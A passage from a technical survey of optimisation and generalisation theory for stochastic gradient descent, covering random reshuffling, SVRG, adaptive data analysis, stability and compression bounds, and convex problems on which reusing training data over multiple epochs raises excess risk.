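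Lai and Lim refuted the conjecture by rewriting it as an upper and a lower bound on a polynomial whose variables are matrices, rather than by searching for matrices that violate it. By an algebraic theorem, the noncommutative Positivstellensatz, such a bound holds exactly when a related polynomial is a sum of squares of a particular form. A computer can check this by solving a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation problem. For n = m = 5, the best possible bound was weaker than the conjectured one. For products of four matrices, the conjecture passed the test for sets of four and five, and larger sets remained open.

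The refutation ruled out a promising approach to a general proof, but it did not provide a learning problem on which reshuffling is slower. Christopher De Sa constructed one in the same year. Safran and Shamir remark that reshuffling still reaches an error so small in this example that tracking it requires exact arithmetic, so the disadvantage hardly matters in practice.

### Reshuffling is never worse in the worst case

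Until 2026, the theory for smooth convex losses covered reshuffling only at step sizes below about 1/(nL). With a million examples, this is a millionth of the step size that theorems allow for sampling with replacement. *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026) raised the limit to 1/(6L). An extended version, *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026), covers every step size below 2/L, beyond which even full gradient descent can diverge.

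The theorem assumes that the loss on every training example is convex and smooth, that F_S attains its minimum, and that SGD draws a new independent order for each epoch. It does not require strong convexity. It bounds the expected loss of a weighted average of all the models in the run. Let D be the distance from the starting point to a minimiser of F_S, and σ*² the mean squared length of the individual gradients at that minimiser. For a constant step size η up to 1/L, and the same L for every example, the bounds on excess empirical loss are, up to constant factors,

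- D²/(ηT) + ησ*² with replacement, and
- D²/(ηT) + ησ*² · min{1, ηnL} with reshuffling.

The bound for reshuffling is never larger than the bound for sampling with replacement, and its noise term is smaller when η is below 1/(nL). Liu also proved that both bounds are tight up to constant factors once ηLT is at least 1, so they describe what happens on the hardest problems. De Sa's example does not contradict this, because it concerns one particular problem and the last model of the run instead of the average of the models.

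"Never worse" here means up to a constant factor. If both schemes use their best step size, reshuffling gets a strictly better rate only after more than n(LD/σ*)² epochs. With 1,000 examples and LD equal to σ*, this threshold is 1,000 epochs. For shorter runs, the theorem shows that reshuffling is safe but does not explain why it often does better in practice.

In the proof, Liu compares the actual epoch with an imaginary one in which two examples are swapped, which avoids treating the epoch as a single step. Gradient steps on smooth convex losses never move two models further apart if the step size is at most 2/L, so the swap changes the model only slightly, and this limits the bias of the next gradient. Proofs of algorithmic stability use much the same idea, but they replace an example instead of moving it.

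### Variance reduction

Reshuffling makes the noise of individual gradients cancel over an epoch. Variance reduction removes the noise more directly, using the full gradient, which can be computed exactly on a finite dataset. The best-known method is SVRG. The streaming version mentioned earlier estimates the gradient at the anchor model from a batch of fresh examples, while the original computes the gradient of F_S there exactly, with one pass over the dataset at the start of each round. It then takes corrected steps using examples drawn at random from the dataset, and the noise in these steps disappears as the model and the anchor approach the minimiser. SGD with a constant step size would keep fluctuating around the minimum, whereas the error of SVRG shrinks by a constant factor in every round when F_S is strongly convex.

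SVRG takes on the order of (n + κ) ln(1/ε) gradient evaluations to reach an excess empirical loss of ε, where κ is now L/μ. With 10,000 examples and κ = 1,000, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 25,000 evaluations, or two and a half passes, ignoring constant factors. For SGD with replacement, each further digit multiplies the total number of steps by ten.

Shamir showed that, for regularised least squares, SVRG can shuffle the data once at the start and then read it in sequence, provided the condition number is smaller than the number of examples n by a logarithmic factor. This helps when several machines each hold a random share of the dataset, because each machine can take its steps on its own share without exchanging examples. Earlier guarantees, based on sampling with replacement, covered this arrangement only for condition numbers up to about √n.

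A fresh-sample oracle offers no direct counterpart, because no finite number of draws gives ∇F exactly. Streaming SVRG can only estimate it, and a more accurate estimate requires more data. For instance, no method for estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 can guarantee an expected squared error below 1/N from N draws.

### From the training set to new data

The same statistical limit applies to a fixed dataset, although the rates above do not include it. In the example of estimating a mean from 100 points, 1,000 draws with replacement leave an excess empirical loss of about 0.0005. Ten shuffled epochs remove that loss but lower the excess risk only from 0.0055 to 0.0050.

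Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) found the same for variance reduction in *Learning Theory of the SVRG*. They proved that, for non-negative, smooth, convex losses, SVRG reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n, or 1/(nμ) up to logarithmic factors when the losses are μ-strongly convex. These are the best rates any method can guarantee from n examples. So SVRG can fit the training set to any precision in a few passes, but beyond a certain point more precision does not improve the guarantee for new data.

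Shamir's other results connect the two losses for a single pass. They concern linear predictors, whose loss depends on w only through the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with the input x, apart from a possible regularisation term. The inputs have length at most 1, the weights have length at most B, and the loss is bounded, convex and M-Lipschitz in the prediction. If an algorithm has regret of order BM√T on every sequence of T such losses, as SGD does, then after one pass in random order its average model has an expected excess empirical loss of order BM/√n. If F_S is also strongly convex and the loss is smooth in the prediction, SGD achieves order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on the problem.

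The bound requires only the order to be random, so it holds for any dataset, including one chosen by hand. The proof starts from the formula for the bias and bounds the difference between used and unused examples for all allowed predictors at once. This is a form of uniform convergence, applied to a random split of a fixed dataset. It leads to large constants, so with B = M = 1 the theorem guarantees an excess empirical loss of at most 0.05 only for about 330,000 examples or more.

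If the data points are themselves independent draws from P, the one-pass bound from the previous section applies to the same run, so its expected excess risk is below 2BM/√n, ignoring regularisation. With linear predictors, a single pass therefore brings both the empirical and the population loss close to their minima. For general convex losses, however, one pass may leave the empirical loss high. If the loss has kinks, later passes can lower the empirical loss while raising the population loss.

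## What has to be proved once examples are reused

The one-pass proof no longer applies from the second epoch on, so a guarantee for new data needs a separate bound on the generalisation gap. This gap can appear even when the data contain no pattern to learn.

### A majority vote on coin flips

Suppose we label each of 10,000 examples by tossing a fair coin, then use these labels to score 100 classifiers that guess at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. We then reverse all the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%. Finally, the 100 classifiers vote on each label.

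On a typical label, the expected number of correct votes is now 50.4 instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right slightly more often than not. For k classifiers and n labels, with k much smaller than n, the expected accuracy of the vote is about

1/2 + (1/π) · √(k/n),

which is 53.2% here. On new examples the vote scores 50%, since nobody can predict a coin toss. Each classifier overstates its accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, but the vote turns these small errors into one eight times as large.

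Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used nearly the same trick to attack the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The attacker submits random labels, keeps the submissions that beat chance and then submits their majority vote. In a simulation where the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels, the attacker's leaderboard score improved with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Honest competitors may overfit the leaderboard much less. Across 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, leaderboard scores generally differed from scores on separate data by no more than chance would explain.

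Gradient training can overfit in the same way. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an analyst who has n data points with d attributes, all pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and wants a weighted sum of the attributes with a high average. The analyst gives each attribute a weight of size 1/√d with the same sign as its sample average, which amounts to one gradient step that keeps only the signs. The weighted sum then averages √(2d/(πn)) on the sample, or about 0.8 when d equals n, although its true average is zero.

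### What adaptive questions cost

Dwork and colleagues founded the theory of adaptive data analysis, which studies how many questions an analyst can reliably answer from one dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. In the basic version, each question is a function with values between 0 and 1, and the answer should be within α of the function's population average. The table gives the number of examples needed to answer k questions in the worst case, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

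| Choice of questions | Source of the answers | Examples needed | For k = 10,000 and α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | averages over one sample | ln k/α² | 3,700 |
| Adaptive | a fresh sample for each question | k/α² | 4 million |
| Adaptive | averages over one reused sample | k/α² | 4 million |
| Adaptive | one reused sample, with added noise | √k/α² | 40,000 |

For the worst sequence of questions, plain reuse therefore needs as much data as drawing fresh samples. Adding noise to the answers reduces the dependence on k to about √k. Dwork and colleagues proved this with a factor of 1/α^2.5, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the factor to 1/α².

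The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing one example barely changes the probability of any answer. Roughly, an answer is ε-private if the replacement changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Each new question depends on the data only through earlier noisy answers, so it is private too. Bassily and colleagues proved that if all the answers together are α-private, up to a small failure probability, and within α of the sample averages, then they are also within order α of the population averages.

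The square root comes from how privacy losses add up. If each of k answers is ε-private, together they are about √k·ε-private, so setting ε = α/√k keeps the total near α. One example changes a sample average by at most 1/n, and hiding a change of that size takes noise of about 1/(nε) = √k/(nα). The noise is at most α when n is at least √k/α². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can handle many more than n² adaptive questions.

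Blanc (2024) proved in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that random subsampling can provide the protection without added noise. Each question is answered using w examples drawn at random from the dataset, and the answer takes one of r possible values. For T such questions, a dataset of order w√(Tr) examples is enough, whereas fresh batches would use wT. A small subsample rarely includes any particular example, and an answer with few possible values can reveal little about the examples used to compute it.

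Blanc's proof allows about n² yes-or-no questions on single examples, more than differential privacy would give. Suppose that only one example in the dataset leads to the answer "yes". Replacing it changes the probability of "yes" from 1/n to zero, which violates the privacy condition unless the condition tolerates failures with probability 1/n. That tolerance is enough for only about n questions. Blanc's measure of stability averages over which examples are missing, so this rare case has little effect.

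Blanc points out that SGD already subsamples its data. However, the bound improves on fresh batches only when r is smaller than T. A single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and a gradient with a million such entries has 2 to the power of 16 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a neural network updated with full gradients.

### Splitting the population loss

Proofs for reused data usually start from the identity

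F(ŵ) = F_S(ŵ) + [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)].

The developer can measure the first term, the empirical loss, and theory has to bound the second, the generalisation gap. (Another split compares the model with one trained for equally many steps on fresh data.)

The same approach bounds the excess risk. On average, the lowest empirical loss is no higher than the lowest population loss (0.495 against 0.5 in the earlier example of estimating a mean from 100 points), because the empirical minimiser is chosen to fit the sample. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected gap plus the expected optimisation error, where the optimisation error is F_S(ŵ) minus the minimum of F_S. More training usually lowers the optimisation error but may widen the gap.

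### Uniform convergence

One way to bound the gap is to bound it for every model that training could possibly produce. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1. For a single model chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that empirical and population loss differ by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). For a finite class H with |H| models, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

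|F(w) − F_S(w)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For the 100 random classifiers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.0 percentage points. The majority vote has a larger gap, 3.2 points, but the bound does not apply to it because it is not one of the 100. It belongs to a class of 2¹⁰⁰ votes, one for each choice of which classifiers to reverse, and the bound for that class is 6.0 points.

The bound covers every model in the class, so it holds however the algorithm picks one and however many epochs it takes. But the bound depends on the size of the class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 then takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ examples, over 400,000 times as many as ImageNet contains.

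This problem remains even when the loss is convex. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) recall in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that for convex Lipschitz losses with d parameters, uniform convergence can be no faster than order √(d/n). Bounds based on uniform convergence therefore grow with d, unlike the one-pass bound.

### Algorithmic stability

Stability proofs consider only the models that the algorithm actually produces. Let A(S) be the model that algorithm A returns for the training set S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every test example z,

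E[ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices.

To see why this bounds the gap, swap the example zᵢ in S for a new independent draw, and call the result S⁽ⁱ⁾. The model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) has never used zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ is an expected population loss. Since S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ have the same distribution, this is also the expected population loss of A(S). Therefore

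E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = average over i of E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)],

and the right-hand side is at most ε. The argument does not require unbiased gradients, so it still holds after many epochs.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used this to bound the gap of multi-pass SGD. Assume the loss on every example is convex, every gradient has norm at most G, the curvature is at most L, and every step size is at most 2/L. Run SGD on S and on S′ from the same starting point with the same random picks, and let Δₜ be the distance between the two models after step t.

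- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that S and S′ share. A gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two models further apart, so Δₜ ≤ Δₜ₋₁.
- With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs. Each model then moves by at most ηₜG, so Δₜ ≤ Δₜ₋₁ + 2ηₜG.

On average, the distance grows by at most 2Gηₜ/n per step. Adding up the steps, and using the fact that the loss changes by at most G times the distance between the models, gives

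expected gap ≤ (2G²/n) · (η₁ + … + η_T).

With G = 1, 10,000 examples and a constant step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. The bound also holds for shuffled data, where SGD uses the differing example exactly once per epoch.

A smaller step size can offset the growth. For the average of the models in the run, Hardt and colleagues halve the bound on the gap. Under sampling with replacement, the optimisation error of that average is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, where D is again the diameter of the set of allowed models. If one adds the two bounds and chooses the best constant step size for K epochs, the expected excess risk is at most

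DG · √((2 + 1/K)/n).

For D = G = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.0173 for one epoch and 0.0145 for ten, while the best step size falls from about 0.006 to 0.0007. The direct one-pass proof gives 0.01. So in this analysis extra epochs are safe if the steps are small enough, but the guarantee never becomes as good as the direct one for a single pass.

Strong convexity removes the dependence on training time. If every loss has curvature of at least μ, each step pulls the two models closer together, and the gap is at most 2G²/(μn) for a constant step size up to 1/L. With μ = 0.1 and the other values as before, this bound is 0.002, even after a million epochs.

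Without convexity, a gradient step can move the models apart even on a shared example. Hardt and colleagues note that SGD often takes many steps before it first picks the differing example, and the models are identical until then. If the step size at step t is at most c/t, the later steps are small, which limits how far the models can separate. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is then at most of order T^(1 − 1/(Lc + 1))/n. With G = L = c = 1 and 10,000 examples, the full bound is about 0.03 after one epoch and 0.28 after 100. The condition on the step sizes is severe, because a million steps of size c/t add up to only about 14c.

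### Losses with kinks

The proof for convex losses also needs smoothness. Suppose the loss is the absolute error |w − z| with z = 0, and two models are at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves them to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198 even though both used the same example.

Bassily and colleagues (2020) worked out how much damage such steps can do. Convexity still limits the increase in the squared distance to (2Gη)² per step on a shared example, so after T steps these increases contribute at most 2Gη√T to the distance. With the contribution of the differing example, the expected distance is at most

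2Gη√T + 4GηT/n.

The second term resembles the bound for smooth losses, but the first does not shrink as the dataset grows. For G = 1, 10,000 examples and the usual one-pass step size of 1/√n = 0.01, the first term is already 2 after one epoch, which makes the bound vacuous if the set of allowed models has diameter 1. Bassily and colleagues constructed losses showing that both terms are unavoidable up to constants when the model has enough parameters (10,000 in this example).

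For K epochs, their bound on the gap is of order (√(Kn) + K)η. It gives an excess risk of order 1/√n only if SGD takes about n² steps with a step size of order n^(−3/2). For 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 epochs with a step size of about one millionth. One-pass SGD achieves the same rate in n steps, so stability cannot explain its success on these losses. Uniform convergence also fails to explain it on some convex problems.

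### Multi-pass and momentum SGD

Uniform stability is defined by the worst pair of datasets and the worst test example, so its bounds depend on the largest possible gradient and not on the actual distribution of the data. On-average stability is defined by an expectation over random datasets and replacement examples. It is difficult to analyse for multi-pass SGD because the model is correlated with the examples being reused.

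Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026) bounded the effect of this correlation for smooth, strongly convex losses in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*. Their bound is the ordinary gradient noise plus a multiple of the squared distance already accumulated between the two runs. If n is large enough compared with the condition number, strong convexity pulls the two runs together by more than the second term can push them apart. The analysis covers preconditioned SGD, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix P to take longer steps in some directions than in others. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the excess risk after many epochs is of order tr(PΣ)/n, with further factors that depend on the curvature and on P. Here Σ describes the gradient noise and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

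The best P is the inverse of the curvature matrix H. The numerator is then tr(H⁻¹Σ), the effective dimension, which is essentially σ² from the one-pass guarantee of Frostig and colleagues. Multi-pass SGD therefore reaches the usual statistical rate in this setting, without a gap that grows with the number of epochs. A badly chosen P can make the constant much larger.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) studied momentum, where each update follows a running sum of past gradients that is multiplied by β at every step. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. For smooth convex losses, Lei and colleagues proved that momentum worsens the stability bound by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − β)^(3/2), which is about 32 for the common choice β = 0.9. A smaller step size compensates,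 and after at least about n/(1 − β) steps the excess risk is of order 1/√n, the best possible rate.

Their bound does not require Lipschitz losses. It contains the sum of the empirical losses during the run, so fitting the data quickly improves stability. However, it allows only small step sizes. For β = 0.9 in the standard form of momentum, the limit is 0.0025/L, compared with 0.33/L for β = 0 in the same theorem.

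### Compression bounds for language models

Another approach adapts the finite-class bound to the complexity of each model. It replaces ln|H| with the length of the trained model's encoding in nats (about 1.44 bits each), using a code fixed before seeing the data. A model that compresses well then has a small bound, even if it belongs to an enormous class.

Applying this to language models is difficult because the tokens in a document are not independent. One could treat whole documents as the examples, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Document-level bounds were non-vacuous only when the model was compressed more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance.

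*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses individual tokens instead. For a model fixed in advance, it compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. The running total of these differences is a martingale, as in online-to-batch conversion. But a trained language model is not fixed in advance, because it has already used every token. The paper therefore makes its bound on the total hold for all models at once, with a larger allowance for models that need longer codes to describe them. The result then holds regardless of the number of epochs.

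Let C be the code length divided by the number of training tokens. Earlier martingale bounds on the gap were of order √C. Finzi and colleagues reduced the main term to order C by proving a version of Freedman's inequality, which accounts for the variation of the losses.

They applied it to compute-optimal models, which use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. If one rounds each parameter to 3 bits, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimated these contributions to the bound:

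| Contribution | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C times the loss of random guessing (about 11) | 1.2 |
| Mixing in some random guessing, to keep the worst loss finite | 0.5 |
| Loss of accuracy from rounding the parameters | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. Adding this to a training loss of about 2 nats gives a guarantee of 3.8 nats for the rounded and mixed model, far below the 11 nats at which the bound would become vacuous. The guarantee is still loose, because a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 7 tokens, while a loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 45.

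Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound with 4-bit rounding on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed. The guaranteed loss fell as the models grew, and the improvement came from the training loss and the smaller contributions. The two largest contributions stayed constant because the number of bits per training token did not change.

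To argue that the gap itself should keep shrinking, they estimated how much information a model absorbs from its data. The estimate is the area between the training curve and the final model's loss, over all tokens. In the Pythia runs, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, which would make C fall with scale. For models of this size, it gives weaker bounds than rounding does. By extrapolation, it would become smaller than the rounding-based estimate only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

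This argument takes the shape of the training curve as given, so it does not explain why large models absorb so little information per parameter. Finzi and colleagues also do not explain why the training loss falls with scale as it does. Their bound applies to new tokens that follow contexts in the training corpus, so a guarantee for entirely new documents would need a further argument.

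## Convex problems where a second pass undoes the first

For convex losses with kinks, stability bounds for repeated data become vacuous at the usual one-pass step size. Vacuous bounds alone do not prove that reuse does harm. On some of these problems, however, one pass of SGD reaches the best rate any method can guarantee, and a second pass over the same examples raises the excess risk to a constant that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

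This section uses the same setting as the one-pass proof, known as stochastic convex optimisation, and takes the allowed models to be the ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. SGD starts at the centre, so the best model w* is at most distance 1 away. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the one-pass bound on the excess risk is 1/√n for any d. At a kink, where the gradient does not exist, SGD uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any straight line or plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. For the absolute value |w| at w = 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

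### Empirical minimisers that overfit

In 2010, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan showed that an ERM can fail in this setting. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) describes the 2010 example. Each data point z is a list of d fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and the loss is the sum of z(k)·w(k)² over all coordinates k. The population loss is half the squared length of w, so the best model is w = 0. But each coordinate has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being 0 in all n training examples. If d is much larger than 2ⁿ, at least one coordinate is almost certainly 0 in every example, and the model that is 1 at that coordinate and 0 elsewhere has an empirical loss of zero and a population loss of 1/2. With 20 examples, this takes millions of parameters, so the construction proves only that some ERMs need about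 log d examples.

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, raised this to order d. A d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many directions that are far from parallel. Feldman takes a set U of at least 2^(d/6) vectors of length 1, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each training example is a random subset V of U that includes each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

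ℓ(w, V) = max{1/2, the largest ⟨v, w⟩ over all v in V}.

This function is convex and 1-Lipschitz because it is a maximum of functions with these properties. At w = 0, the loss is 1/2 for every V, the lowest possible value. At a vector u from U, the loss is 1 if V contains u and 1/2 if it does not, since no other vector in U has an inner product above 1/2 with u. The population loss at u is therefore 3/4.

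In a training set of n examples, each vector in U has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being absent from every example. If n is at most d/6, U contains at least 2ⁿ vectors, so with probability at least 63% some vector u is absent from the whole training set. Every training example then has its minimum loss of 1/2 at u, so u is an ERM, although its excess risk is 1/4. With 600 parameters, this holds for 100 examples, where the one-pass bound is 0.1.

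Describing one of these examples can take 2^(d/6) bits, but Feldman also used error-correcting codes to build a version in which a computer can evaluate each loss in time proportional to d. Another version shows that an ERM can fail even with smooth losses, with an excess risk of 1/128. Adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights does not solve the problem, but a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ of order 1/√n, does because it makes the objective strongly convex and its minimiser stable.

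Feldman's problem also has a good ERM at w = 0, which a sensible algorithm might still find. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem with 6n parameters where, with probability at least 1/2, the ERM is unique and has constant excess risk. Every model whose empirical loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum then also has constant excess risk, so any algorithm that fits the training set this closely overfits. Shalev-Shwartz and co-workers had already found a problem with a unique, bad ERM, but it needed exponentially many parameters, and models with exponentially small training error could still do well on it.

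### How many examples an ERM needs

Feldman proved that guaranteeing an excess risk of at most ε for every ERM takes at least order d/ε + 1/ε² examples. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee, from uniform convergence, required far more data. The table omits constants and logarithms.

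| What has to succeed | Examples needed | For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 1.01 million |
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 100 million |

Carmon and colleagues use coin tosses to explain the difference between the last two rows. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one with probability 1/2 − ε. Distinguishing a probability of ε from one of 2ε takes only about 1/ε tosses, because the variance is low when heads is rare.

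The proof uses the amount by which an example's loss at w exceeds the tangent to that loss at w*. This gap is never negative, because the loss is convex. If w has an excess risk of at least 2ε and w* lies inside the ball, the gap's population average is also at least 2ε. The probability that its average over n examples is below ε then falls exponentially in εn. About (1/ε)^d models cover the ball to within ε, so order (d/ε) · ln(1/ε) examples rule out all the bad models at once. The remaining 1/ε² examples are needed to estimate the slopes of the tangents. The theorem also covers approximate minimisers. With enough data, any model whose empirical loss is within ε of that of w* has an excess risk of at most 40ε.

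### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient of the empirical loss from all n examples at every step. It thus reuses the whole dataset from the second step on. Amir and colleagues showed that for any step size η and number of steps T, there is a convex problem on which the excess risk of GD is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a constant maximum. The second term is large when GD has not moved far enough. The first comes from kinks. Take the loss max{0, w(1), …, w(d)}, which has a kink at the starting point w = 0, and suppose that GD stays there. If a single unusual example pushes all coordinates slightly above zero, GD starts to lower them one after another, by η each. After T steps it is a distance of about η√T from where it would have stayed without that example. Amir and colleagues combined this instability with the coin-toss problem, so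 that GD moves along coordinates that are 0 throughout the training set.

With step size η = 1/√n and T = n steps, GD has an excess risk that does not shrink as n grows. The best step size for a given T is about T^(−3/4), which gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, GD therefore takes about 100 million steps to reach an excess risk of 0.01, while one-pass SGD takes 10,000. Each GD step also processes the entire dataset. Adding a penalty on the squared length of w to the GD objective does not reduce the number of steps.

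The problem of Amir and colleagues has exponentially many parameters. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced the number to order n², and *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) reduced it to order n. Livni also showed that with a step size of order 1/√T and up to about n^1.5 steps, the excess risk of GD can be of order d/n + 1/√n, which is no better than the rate of the worst ERM.

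Very small steps keep η√T low, but GD can still overfit in a long run. Burla and Livni proved that this can happen once ηT reaches order n^1.5. Stability bounds guarantee good performance only when both η√T and ηT/n are small. For ηT between n and n^1.5, the known upper and lower bounds still differ.

If the loss on every example is convex, gradient descent (GD) on n examples can match the one-pass SGD rate of n^(−1/2) by taking about n² tiny steps. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) require only the population loss to be convex, which is enough for the one-pass guarantee. They found a problem of this kind where the excess risk of GD stays at order n^(−5/12) or higher, whatever the step size and number of steps. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.02 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for one pass of SGD.

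### One pass can fit its own training set badly

GD overfits on these problems because it reduces the training loss too far. One-pass SGD can instead underfit. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2023) constructs a convex problem on which one pass of SGD with step size 1/√n has excess risk of order 1/√n, while the empirical loss of its output stays above the minimum by a constant. That empirical loss also exceeds the population loss by a constant, so the generalisation gap is large and negative.

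Each data point in their construction is a long list of zeros and ones, in which ones are rare. The main term of the loss is the length of w, counting only the coordinates where the data point has a one. Since ones are rare, the population loss is close to zero for every allowed model. But the list is so long that at every step some coordinate has had a one in every example so far. A second term of the loss, which has kinks, makes SGD take its next step along this coordinate. The coordinate will almost certainly be zero in all remaining examples, so none of them penalises the step and SGD never reverses it.

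At the end of the pass, about n coordinates equal −η. The i-th training example has a one in roughly n − i of them, which gives it a loss of about η√(n − i). The average training loss is about (2/3)·η√n, or 2/3 for the usual step size. A new example has zeros in almost all of these coordinates, so its loss is close to zero.

This result rules out several explanations of why SGD generalises on convex problems. Uniform convergence cannot be the reason, even over a small set of models chosen using the data, because the empirical and population losses differ at the model SGD returns. Algorithmic stability cannot be the reason either, because even its weakest form, averaged over datasets and replaced examples, equals the expected generalisation gap, which is large here. Implicit regularisation would mean that SGD approximately minimises the empirical loss plus some hidden penalty, but SGD does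 not come close to minimising the empirical loss here, so no reasonable penalty can describe its behaviour. The proof that works is the direct one-pass argument, which does not use the final model's empirical loss.

The original construction needs exponentially many parameters, but the effect does not require models that large. Schliserman and colleagues reduced the number to order n², and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced it to order n log n.

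When the loss on every example is convex, the expected population loss after one pass can exceed the expected empirical loss by at most order 1/√n. This follows because Koren and colleagues proved that even the empirical risk minimiser's training loss is on average at most 4GD/√n below that of w*, the minimiser of the population loss. Here G is the Lipschitz constant and D is the diameter of the set of models.

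The results for sampling with replacement are more reassuring. After n steps, a weighted average of the models has an expected excess risk of at most 10GD/√n, even though many draws are repeats. The weights decline steadily over the run, so the early models count most. These models come mainly from fresh data, because at step t SGD draws an unused example with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. The empirical loss of the weighted average is also close to its minimum, so the generalisation gap is not large in either direction.

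When losses have kinks, shuffling can therefore fit the training set worse than sampling with replacement, the reverse of the worst-case result for smooth convex losses. After K epochs, sampling with replacement brings the excess empirical loss to order 1/√(nK). For a new shuffle in every epoch, Koren and colleagues proved an upper bound of order n^(−1/4)·K^(−1/2) and found problems where the excess is at least of order n^(−1/4)·K^(−3/4). For one epoch over 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.01 with replacement and 0.1 with shuffling. The disadvantage can last for up to about n epochs. If SGD keeps its initial order in every epoch, their upper bound is weaker, n^(−1/4)·K^(−1/4), and covers only runs of at least n epochs.

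### What a second pass can do

Vansover-Hager and colleagues studied what happens to the population loss when SGD continues beyond the first pass. For any step size η and any number of epochs K from 2 to n², they constructed a problem with about 512n parameters. With a probability of at least 1/2, the excess risk after T = nK steps is at least of order

min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}.

This is the same expression as for full-batch GD. It holds for every order of the examples, including a new shuffle in each epoch, and whether SGD returns its last model or an average over the last part of the run. Stability arguments give an upper bound with an additional term ηT/n. This term is no larger than η√T for up to n epochs, so the upper and lower bounds match over that range, apart from constant factors.

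At the step size 1/√n, which is optimal for one pass, η√T is already √2 after two epochs. The next table shows the worst-case rates for 10,000 examples, with constant factors omitted and values capped at 1.

| Epochs | Excess risk with step size 0.01 | Best step size | Excess risk with best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
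| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

A developer who plans to train for two epochs can reduce the harm by taking smaller steps, but the guarantee is still much worse than for one epoch. It returns to the one-epoch level only after about n epochs of tiny steps.

The table shows only how the rates scale, and the constants in the proof are very small. For two epochs at step size 1/√n, the proof guarantees an excess risk of at least about 0.003, which exceeds the one-pass bound only when the dataset has many millions of examples.

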